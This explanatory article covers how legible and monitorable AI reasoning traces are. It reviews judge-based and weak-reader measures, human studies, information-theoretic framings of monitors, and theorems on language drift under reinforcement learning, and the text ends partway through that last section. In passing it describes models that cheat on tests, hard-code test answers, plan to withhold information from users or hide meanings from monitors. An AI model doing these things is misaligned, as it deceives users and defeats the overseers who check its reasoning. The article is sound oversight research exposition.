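# How the legibility of AI reasoning depends on the reader's training

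## What is a chain of thought, and what does it mean for someone to be able to read it?

A chain of thought is the text that some AI systems write out before they give an answer. If a traveller asks whether he can still catch a train, such a system may first note the time, work out how long is left before the train departs, and compare that with how long the walk takes. Developers, outside researchers and other AI systems read this text to check what the system is doing. The check is useful only if the reader can follow the text. That depends partly on how the system writes and partly on who is reading, so developers can make their systems write plainly, or overseers can learn to read what the systems write.

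### How a model comes to write before it answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a short chunk of text, often a common word but sometimes a piece of a rare word or a punctuation mark. To produce a reply, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Everything the model has already written is therefore part of the input to its next step.

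A reasoning model is a language model trained to use this loop to write working notes, sometimes many pages of them, before giving a final answer. The notes for one answer are called a trace.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

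Models get their first writing habits in pretraining, by learning to predict enormous amounts of mostly human text. Developers then train them further, and two methods matter here because they treat the trace differently.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example texts and train the model to imitate them. Each example has a question $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $y$. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the quantity that this training pushes down as

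$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_{(z,y)} D(z,y \mid x)\,\ln \pi(z,y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $D$ gives how often a trace and answer occur together in the example data and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to that same pair. The trace sits inside the formula next to the answer. A model that gives low probability to the example traces scores badly, even if its answers are right.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no example traces. The model writes whatever trace it writes, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the average, over questions and their correct answers, of

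$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

In its pure form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, though developers can add other terms to the reward. Two traces that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same average reward, even if one is in schoolbook English and the other is a string of fragments. RLVR therefore leaves room for language drift, in which a model's wording or word meanings move away from ordinary human language, and for compression, in which traces become shorter through terser wording, omitted steps, or both.

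### Why overseers read traces

An overseer is any person or system responsible for checking what a model does. The overseer is often a monitor, a language model that reads another model's trace, actions, or both. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), it is now typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another this way.

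The standard case for reading traces is a position paper by Korbak and forty colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. They argue that when a model reasons in human language, overseers can search the reasoning for an intent to misbehave. The search will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, but they consider it worth investing in alongside those methods. Models that cheat or fall for a planted instruction often reveal this in the trace. The paper's examples include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

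A model may write down incriminating reasoning on a hard task because the reasoning is too long to complete without notes. On easier tasks, it may simply tend to reason in writing. The authors trust the necessity more than the tendency, since the tendency can weaken if a model learns that someone monitors its traces, or if training rewards short ones. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much the success of monitoring so far depends on each, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

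The argument from necessity ends with the sentence "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought", which has a different basis from the rest. The architecture guarantees that information passes through the trace, but not that anyone can decode it. For that, the argument relies on the habits of human language that models acquire in pretraining, and those habits can change.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes several ways this opportunity could be lost. More training on outcomes alone could make the wording of the reasoning trace less like ordinary language. Rewarding the trace directly, say for brevity or for containing nothing offensive, could make it a worse record of how the model reached its decision. Training the answers to please a rater may also affect the trace indirectly, because the weights that produce the two overlap.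 And new architectures could carry out long reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text.

The paper asks developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents released with a model), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if later training has made its traces harder to monitor. The paper also says a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning directly made a model much better behaved. It takes no position on showing traces to the public, because users could report problems but their attention would also push developers to make traces look safe.

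The recommendations have since moved closer to practice. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes norms based on them, including a default against training traces to "look nice". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice the requested reporting takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office.

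Monitorability has also begun to weaken. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Astra's architecture lets some of its reasoning happen outside natural language. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from the AI Security Institute's own tests that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

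### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Can we read the trace?" combines several questions. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow what is in the trace. Coverage is whether the trace contains the steps needed to reach the final answer. Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can determine properties of the model's behaviour from evidence such as the trace or the model's actions.

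*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a small geometry problem to distinguish legibility from coverage. A slightly longer version distinguishes all four. Someone asks a model, in English, for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The model's working folder contains a file with the answer key. The overseer sees only the trace and wants to know whether the model opened that file.

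| What fails | The trace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, for the person who asked | "Die Lösungsdatei bleibt zu. Nach dem Satz des Pythagoras: √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5." | The model left the file closed and worked out the answer as written. A monitor that knows German can tell. |
| Coverage | "Answer key left closed. I must compute √25 = 5." | The model left the file closed and got from 3 and 4 to 25 without writing it down. |
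| Faithfulness | "Answer key left closed. By Pythagoras, √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5." | The model left the file closed but produced 5 from memory of this well-known triangle. The derivation played no part. |
| Monitorability | "By Pythagoras, √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5." | The model worked out the answer as written. It had also opened the file, without using it, and the trace has no mention of that. |

In each row, the other three properties hold. An overseer who could also see the model's actions would catch the opened file in the last row, so monitorability depends on the model, the evidence and the overseer together. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly. Emmons and colleagues measure legibility and coverage instead because, as they observe, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace.

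The German row works only because there are two readers. The person who asked can't follow the trace, but the monitor can. If there were only one reader, and that reader couldn't follow the trace at all, they would learn almost nothing about the file from it, so monitorability from the trace would fail along with legibility.

### Legible to whom, and for what

Whether a chain of thought is legible depends on who is reading it and for what purpose. It is legible if the reader, with the knowledge and tools they actually have, can get from it what that purpose requires. If the reader or purpose isn't specified, two people can disagree about whether a chain of thought is legible even if they agree on all the facts.

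Researchers have assumed different readers without always pointing this out. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, find that the intended reader in earlier papers is sometimes a weak model checking a stronger one, sometimes a human, and sometimes an AI judge, and the choice affects any numerical score. Emmons and colleagues choose the person who wrote the prompt, working unaided. They therefore give a German trace for an English question zero out of four for legibility, though a German speaker might give it full marks. They defend this strict rule by arguing that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language, but they allow that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation.

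Mixed languages are a real case. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese in its traces, and Sullivan and Koller add that it is unclear how far this counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too. Take an invented trace about the traveller:

> It is 9:15 and the train leaves at 9:40. 还有二十五分钟。 The walk takes thirty minutes, so he will miss it. 先别告诉用户。 Offer the taxi.

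A reader who knows no Chinese can still check the conclusion, because the first Chinese sentence means "twenty-five minutes left", which anyone can work out by subtraction. The second means "don't tell the user yet". The trace is therefore legible to an English reader for checking the arithmetic but not for finding out whether the model is withholding something, and the reader may not suspect that anything is missing. A bilingual person, or a monitor that handles both languages, can do both.

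Even people who share a language read for different purposes. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in traces concentrated on different parts. One asked whether the initial plan was reasonable, another focused on the key assumptions and results, and another watched for repetition. A trace with a clear plan and muddled algebra would suit the first participant much better than the second.

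Specialised English raises the same issue in a milder form. Users call the idiosyncratic style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish", and some have built tools that turn it into plain English. Sullivan and Koller reproduce one example, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge."

In software, merging or landing a change means adding it to the shared code. A programmer will probably understand the Claudish sentence after a moment's irritation. Someone outside software may stumble over "gated" and "land". The translation helps with both, but this reader still has to know what merging is. Readers can still learn from the translation who may change the code. But "gated" arguably suggests that some mechanism enforces the rule, while the translation could equally describe an unenforced custom. That difference might matter to an overseer who wants to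 know whether a model is looking for a way around a barrier.

### Constraining the writer and training the reader

If an overseer can't follow a model's traces well enough for their purpose, one policy is to constrain how the model writes so that an ordinary reader can follow. An ordinary reader is a person or model that knows everyday language and the field of the task but has no special training on the model's way of writing. Developers can do this with SFT on plainly written traces, or with a legibility penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of traces judged hard to read. If the model then performs worse at its tasks, the loss in performance is called a legibility tax.

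The other policy is to train the reader and let the model write as it does. A trained reader is a person or model that has learned to read the writing of one model or family of models, such as an engineer who has spent months with a system's shorthand or a monitor fine-tuned on the system's traces. A trained reader that restates traces in plain language for other people is a translator. The Claudish tools are a small, informal example. People who rely on the translation also need a way to know that it is accurate.

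Training someone to read a chain of thought leaves the model under oversight unchanged, unlike constraining how the model writes. But it can't recover reasoning that left no sign in the text, as may happen when a model does part of its thinking outside language. Constraining the model's wording doesn't add that reasoning to the text either, unless the developer also makes the model write down the missing steps.

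Developers can combine requirements for plain English with training for the monitor. A company might require plain English wherever a model states a plan or describes an action, allow shorthand inside long calculations, and train a monitor on the shorthand. Or it might train the monitor first and penalise only the passages that the monitor still can't follow.

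## Which reader does each measure of legibility assume?

To compare plainer writing and better-trained readers as ways to improve legibility, developers need to measure it. The result can vary a lot depending on which reader the measure assumes. DeepSeek-R1, which is related to the R1-Zero model that mixed English and Chinese, gets a nearly perfect legibility score from one kind of reader and a middling score from another.

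### A judge that stands in for the user

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a prompt that any capable language model can follow to grade traces. The model gives each trace one score from 0 to 4 for legibility and another for coverage.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or wholly in a different language from the question | None of the steps that the answer needed |
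| 1 | Small pieces make sense | A few of the steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed | Some steps, but several important ones are missing |
| 3 | Clear apart from the odd phrase | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Clear throughout, in the language of the question | Every step that isn't trivial |

The legibility scores assume a patient reader, the person who typed the question, working without help. A trace can wander or go wrong and still get a 4, as long as a person could follow it. The judge sees only traces from hard problems that the model solved. On easy problems, the trace may be a justification that played no part in finding the answer, and on problems the model failed, a muddled trace may only show that the problem was too hard.

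The coverage scores assume a different reader, one who has the user's expertise and reads the text after an expert has translated or decoded it. The German trace scores 0 for legibility but 4 for coverage because a translation would recover the whole derivation. A line of bare arithmetic that never mentions Pythagoras gets 4 for legibility but 3 for coverage.

Together, the two scores help in choosing a policy, because a trained reader has the most to gain where legibility is low and coverage is high.

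Emmons and colleagues tested the judge by damaging good traces. They first degraded the trace for one chemistry problem by hand and revised the judge's prompt until the scores matched their expectations. Then they automatically garbled traces from two sets of very hard questions. They encoded some in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, or ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They rewrote others in an invented language or switched languages every few words. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the available marks to between 0 and 50%. Deleting paragraphs lowered coverage scores but often left legibility scores unchanged.

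The judge detects gross damage. But Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which reads German perfectly well, and a model of that strength can often undo ROT13. Its legibility score is therefore an estimate of how well a less able reader could follow the text. They report no human ratings of the benchmark traces to compare with this estimate. They also acknowledge that the judge's own ability affects the coverage score, because it determines which steps seem too obvious to need writing down.

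Five reasoning models from 2025 scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. No trace scored below 2 for legibility. The judge took marks off for repetition, convoluted structure, and DeepSeek-R1's occasional lapses into Chinese.

When the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, the models ranked in the same order for legibility, and Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference. But the share of legibility marks Qwen3 235B lost rose from 2.7% to 6.4%. Flash may be stricter, or it may be less able to follow the traces, in which case the score partly reflects Flash's reading ability when it is supposed to reflect a person's.

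### Weaker models that try to finish the reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues set the reader a task instead of asking for an opinion. If a weaker model can follow a trace, they reason, it should be able to take over partway through and reach the right answer. They call their measure transfer utility, and it works like this:

1. A reasoning model solves a problem and the researchers keep its trace.
2. They cut the trace after every third sentence, which gives a series of longer and longer openings.
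3. A weaker model receives the problem and one opening, as if it had written the opening itself. It continues for up to 1,024 tokens and gives an answer.
4. The researchers record whether the answer is right, and repeat this for every opening.

The score for a reasoning model $T$ is

$$\mathrm{TU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu_T(x)$$

where $X$ is a grid of positions (2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of the trace) and $\mu_T(x)$ is how often the weaker models answer correctly after reading the first $x$% of one of $T$'s traces. In words, it is the weaker models' average accuracy over the whole length of the trace.

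Suppose a trace has 12 sentences, so the cuts come after sentences 3, 6, 9 and 12. If a weak reader fails at the first two cuts and succeeds at the last two, the trace scores about 0.5. If everything important is in the last sentence, the reader succeeds only at the last cut and the trace scores about 0.25.

A second score is based on where in each trace the weak reader first gets the answer right. It is high if these first successes are spread evenly along the traces, and low if they bunch together, as they would if a model revealed the answer at the start.

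The team ran 12 open models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate science questions and 1,585 logic questions from law school admission tests, producing 84,396 traces. The main weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion.

More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the weak readers less. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first in accuracy and 11th of 12 in transfer utility. Longer traces tended to help more (the correlation with length was 0.68), but length doesn't explain the link between accuracy and transfer utility, which was still −0.37 after adjusting for length.

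A correlation of −0.39 leaves plenty of room for exceptions. The most obvious is Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility. But some traces state the answer well before they end, and a weak reader can then just copy it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the ranking without the openings in which a detector found the answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank in transfer utility | Rank without leaked answers (mathematics, science, logic) |
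|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 12, 12, 8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 6, 9, 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

Much of Kimi's lead disappears. DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger exception, since it has the same accuracy and keeps its place. Evidently a capable model can write traces that weak readers can use. The narrow 95% interval around the correlation, −0.42 to −0.36, comes from resampling the traces of the same 12 models, so it doesn't show whether 12 other models would follow the same pattern.

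### Why the choice of weak reader hardly changed the ranking

The ranking of writers barely depended on which weak reader was used. The rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90. Those from OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, correlated with both at 0.80 to 0.96, and those from several stronger readers, the largest with 70 billion parameters, correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. Such similar rankings from such different readers could suggest that legibility is a property of the text.

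That would be going too far, because all these readers learned to read from ordinary text. They differ a great deal in size but much less in the kinds of writing they know. Ten people who have never studied shorthand might agree on which of twelve notebooks is the hardest to read, but you couldn't infer from this how hard it would be for someone who has shared an office with its owner for years. Roytburg and colleagues didn't fine-tune any reader on one model's traces, so their stability result is about ordinary readers.

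Their nearest thing to a reader with inside knowledge is a model from the same family as some of the writers. Replacing Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader raised transfer utility in mathematics by 0.33 for four writers built on Qwen models and by 0.24 for the other eight. The Qwen-based writers rose an average of two places in the rankings for mathematics, one in science and half a place in logic. This is modest evidence that familiarity helps, even without deliberate training, but models from one family may share problem-solving methods as well as a way of writing, and those methods could also explain the gains.

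Scores can also change a lot between readers even when the writers' ranks stay stable. On one set of mathematics problems, the 12 writers scored between 0.49 and 0.75 with Phi-3-Mini as the reader, but between 0.83 and 0.98 with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Scores are more important than ranks to an overseer, because if the monitor can use nearly every trace, it matters little which model came last. But some of the increase doesn't come from reading the traces, because Qwen3-4B can solve many more of these problems than Phi-3-Mini without a trace.

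The purpose of reading made more difference than the reader's size. The small models also acted as monitors, deciding whether a complete trace was correct. Their score was F1, which is high only if a monitor catches most of the wrong traces and most of the traces it flags are wrong. On mathematics with planted errors, F1 rose with transfer utility for Phi-3-Mini (a correlation of 0.85) and OLMo-3-7B (0.84). For Llama-3.2-1B the correlation was −0.61, and that model did worse than chance at telling correct traces from wrong ones. So two readers can largely agree on which traces help them finish a problem but differ greatly in how well they check them.

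In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's traces with naturally occurring mistakes and 73% of Kimi's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. On graduate science, all three monitors were close to chance, and transfer utility predicted nothing once the researchers accounted for length. The researchers suggest that a small model can redo an algebra step but can't learn a chemistry fact it lacks from the trace it is checking. Prover-verifier games, which train a strong model to write for a weak checker, also assume this kind of reader.

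### People who rate traces and people who check them

Small models may not struggle with the same things as people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited four groups of 25 people online. Everyone saw the same five questions about which events overlapped in time, each with an answer and a trace, but the kind of trace varied by group. One group read raw DeepSeek-R1 traces, one read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, one read GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and one read short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5.

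On the statement "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", the raw traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. Readers of the raw traces also found the task much more mentally demanding than readers of the program's traces did (4.65 against 2.31).

Emmons and colleagues' judge gave DeepSeek-R1 99.2% of the marks for legibility. That score isn't directly comparable with the participants' ratings because the tasks and scales differ, but the two kinds of reader also treated long, meandering traces differently. The judge doesn't penalize such a trace if a person could follow it in principle, while the participants actually had to follow it and marked it down.

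Bhambri and colleagues also used the four kinds of trace to fine-tune four small language models. The raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, while the program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the least effective. They conclude that developers should stop expecting one text to serve both purposes and should produce separate explanations for users. That may be good advice for a user who wants to understand an answer, but it is riskier for an overseer, because an explanation written afterwards can leave out what the overseer is looking for.

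These ratings record whether people felt they understood. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested understanding more directly by planting errors. They recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct texts. With a format that states a plan before carrying it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct texts. Yet slightly more participants preferred the format with the plan (26% against 22%).

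Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three people. The difference in finding errors is larger and harder to attribute to chance. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so participants checked reasoning the model had written for display, which is probably tidier. Still, if the people who read best with one format prefer another, asking overseers which traces they find clear is a poor way to decide how models should write.

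In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and had the model regenerate the next sentence to see which removals changed it. They then asked 80 graduates to pick the influential sentence out of four. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither a scientific or technical background nor experience with AI made a difference.

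In one of Levy and colleagues' questions, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that matters is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader could understand every word of this trace, check the multiplication and still choose wrongly, because a sentence's influence depends more on how the model moves from phrase to phrase than on the argument. The result is therefore more about faithfulness than legibility. Levy and colleagues call the difficulty a fundamental limitation, but they didn't give anyone practice with feedback. Accuracy varied with the source of the trace, from 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's to 20.9% on Qwen3's, but not with the participants' background. No one has tested whether a person could learn one model's patterns.

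### Information that depends on the reader

All of these measures can be seen as special cases of one idea from information theory. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, the information a text carries about something doesn't depend on who reads it. An encrypted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version of information that depends on which readers are allowed.

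Let $Z$ be a trace and $Y$ something that the overseer wants to know, such as whether the model is hiding something from the user. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of readers, where each reader $f$ is a rule that turns a trace into probabilities for $Y$. The uncertainty that remains after reading is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the reader's surprise at the truth, in bits, and the formula takes the average surprise of the best reader in the class. Usable information is the amount by which the trace reduces that uncertainty:

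$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader gets no trace. A technical condition ensures that readers may ignore the text, so usable information can't be negative on average. If the class contains every possible reader, the formula gives Shannon's quantity again.

Suppose that half of the traces like the one about the traveller and his train contain the Chinese for "don't tell the user yet" and half contain the Chinese for "tell the user now". Before reading, the overseer faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Readers to whom all Chinese looks alike still face one bit after reading, so they get no usable information. Bilingual readers get one bit. A learner who is right 90% of the time, and is 90% confident in each reading, gets about 0.53 bits.

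The class $\mathcal{V}$ can be narrow, containing only English speakers as they are today, or wide, also containing English speakers as they could be after a lesson on those two phrases. The narrow class measures how legible a trace is now, and the wide class measures how legible it could become if readers were trained. Much of the disagreement over whether a compressed trace is legible may be about which class to use.

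The same framework explains why translation is useful. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a text adds usable information because it puts the text in a form the available readers can handle, even though no processing can add information by Shannon's measure. Translating the Chinese sentence increases the usable information for an English-speaking overseer from zero bits to one.

Transfer utility also counts problems that a strong reader could have solved without the trace. The subtraction in the second formula corrects for this, so usable information measures only the improvement from the trace.

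Measuring usable information requires examples in which $Y$ is known. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more reliable with more examples, and that a richer class of readers generally requires more of them. This could make measurement difficult for overseers, since labelled examples of a model hiding something are scarce.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative" and also describes a version for single texts. That version is negative when a reader would have made a better prediction by ignoring the text. It would be negative, for example, for a trace that reassures an overseer about a dishonest model.

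### Two reasons why a monitor can fall short

When a monitor performs badly, an overseer needs to know whether it can't read the traces or can't judge what it reads. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems by treating monitoring as two steps. The monitor first predicts the model's output $O$ from the question $X$ and the trace $Z$, and then decides whether that output has the property $Y$.

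Suppose a coding model has to write a program that passes some tests, and its trace contains the shorthand "hc t1 t2", for hard-coding the answers to tests 1 and 2. A monitor that can't interpret the shorthand won't predict what the program will do. Anwar and colleagues call this kind of error the information gap. Another monitor may predict what the program will do but not classify it as cheating, which is an elicitation error.

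They compare the monitor with an ideal one that makes both steps perfectly. If $\epsilon$ is the average mismatch between the two monitors' verdicts, then

$$\epsilon\le\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O\mid X,Z)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y\mid X,O)\big)\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

$\pi$ gives the model's real probabilities for each output, and $q$ gives the monitor's estimate of them. $g$ is the true rule for judging outputs, and $v$ is the monitor's version. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The monitor's accuracy can then fall short of the ideal by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. This guarantee is loose, since a mismatch of $\epsilon = 0.02$ allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points.

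A larger monitor, more computing time or better instructions can reduce elicitation error. To reduce the information gap, Anwar and colleagues suggest using a monitor that better predicts the model under oversight, or adapting the monitor on samples of that model's questions, traces and outputs. Adapting the monitor amounts to training a reader. If the monitor is a copy of the model, the information gap is zero by construction. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide meanings in its traces was best monitored by itself. But the mathematics assumes that the copy reports what it knows, and a model that hides meanings from its overseers may not do so.

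Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models are still poor at hiding meaning in text. Roytburg and colleagues' results on graduate science seem to be an example of this error. The small models could often reach the right answer with the help of a trace, but could hardly tell a sound trace from a faulty one. If this is typical, teaching a monitor one model's way of writing would help little today, but would help more if traces move further from ordinary language.

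Training can't help a reader find information that the trace doesn't contain. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace as well as the question can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the trace and the property being monitored, given the question. They later use a related quantity as a training reward. Their analysis covers only properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It doesn't cover an intention that the model mentions in its trace but hasn't yet acted on, which may be what an overseer would most like to find.

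## Why does a model's reasoning drift away from ordinary language?

RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of the wording that leads to them, so a model keeps the human writing habits it learned in pretraining only if something else preserves them.

### When the reward ignores the message

Researchers studied this problem in much simpler systems before reasoning models existed. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a two-player game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both players win if the executor pushes the red button for a triangle or the blue button for a square.

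They can win every time by using the messages in their English senses or by swapping the senses, so that the executor pushes blue on reading "push red". The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so using the English senses earns no extra reward.

Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the message that English calls for, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor does what the message means in English. Training changes them at the rates

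$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12$$

Jacob and colleagues prove that if the two probabilities start with a sum below 1, the players end up with the swapped meanings. For example, if the executor starts by obeying the English meaning of a message 60% of the time, but the instructor picks the right message only 30% of the time, the executor learns to do the opposite of what it reads.

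Adding a second instructor prevents this. It shares the executor but plays a version of the game with the winning buttons reversed. If the instructors start out alike, their influences on the executor cancel at first, while both learn how it already interprets the messages. An executor that initially obeys more than half the time therefore keeps the English meanings. Training neural networks on several versions of a strategy game with hundreds of possible commands also reduced drift.

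A reasoning model plays both parts, since it writes a trace and then reads it to produce an answer. It also starts with a far better command of English than these players, so the game is only a loose analogy. The game is still relevant to the dispute over reasoning models because it shows how a starting point can determine a meaning that the reward leaves open.

### Drift as a distance from human writing

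Sullivan and Koller define drift for reasoning models mathematically. They imagine a distribution $P$ that gives the probability of a person writing trace $z$ and answer $y$ in response to question $x$. Nobody can compute $P$, but it allows them to define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{(z,y)}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence of the model from people. For each trace and answer, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely a person is to write them than the model is. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often people write that trace and answer. The divergence grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would write.

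Drift can be large when a model's text is readable and small when much of it isn't. Suppose people introduce a conclusion with "so" half the time and "therefore" half the time. A model that writes "so" 99% of the time, but otherwise matches people, has a drift of about 1.6. If it never writes "therefore", its drift is infinite, though readers would have no trouble understanding it. A model that writes gibberish half the time and writes like people the other half has a drift of only about 0.7.

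### What the three theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. They represent an RLVR run as a series of versions of a model in which the expected reward never falls. For any starting model,

$$\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

where the supremum, roughly the maximum, is over all such runs. To prove this, they blend the starting model with one that writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the second model's share of the blend approaches 100%, the reward doesn't fall and the drift grows without limit.

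Sullivan and Koller make clear that the theorem doesn't imply a real training run will end up there. They cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The paper's second theorem is that $\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)$ stays at or below a finite limit $\gamma$ during SFT if the model's fit to the example texts never gets worse. The proof assumes that every possible text has at least a tiny probability under both human writing and the distribution of examples. Under that assumption, a model that comes close to ruling out human-like traces must fit the examples badly.

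But a finite limit can still be enormous, because it depends on how much more likely people are to write any given trace than the source of the examples is, and that ratio could be extremely large for traces thousands of tokens long. The theorem would also hold if all the examples were in dense Claudish. SFT keeps a model's traces close to its examples, so the traces stay readable only if the examples are readable.

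The third theorem has the most serious implications for oversight. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be the set of models with drift of at most $\epsilon$, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be expected reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta$ such that

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal B(\delta)}\mathcal R(\pi)>\max_{\pi\in\mathcal B(\epsilon)}\mathcal R(\pi)$$

Relaxing the limit far enough always allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't improve the monitorability of frontier models during RLVR without harming performance.

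The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People give every answer at least occasionally, so this model's drift is infinite. For any limit on drift, blending a little of this model into the best model within the limit raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the limit, because otherwise it would be the better model within it.

This argument doesn't depend on the wording of the trace. Imagine a problem for which people write a sound derivation and the right answer 90% of the time, and make a slip the other 10%. A model learns to write derivations exactly like the sound ones and makes fewer slips:

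| How often the model slips | Drift | Can an ordinary reader follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10, like people | 0 | Yes |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Never | Infinite | Yes |

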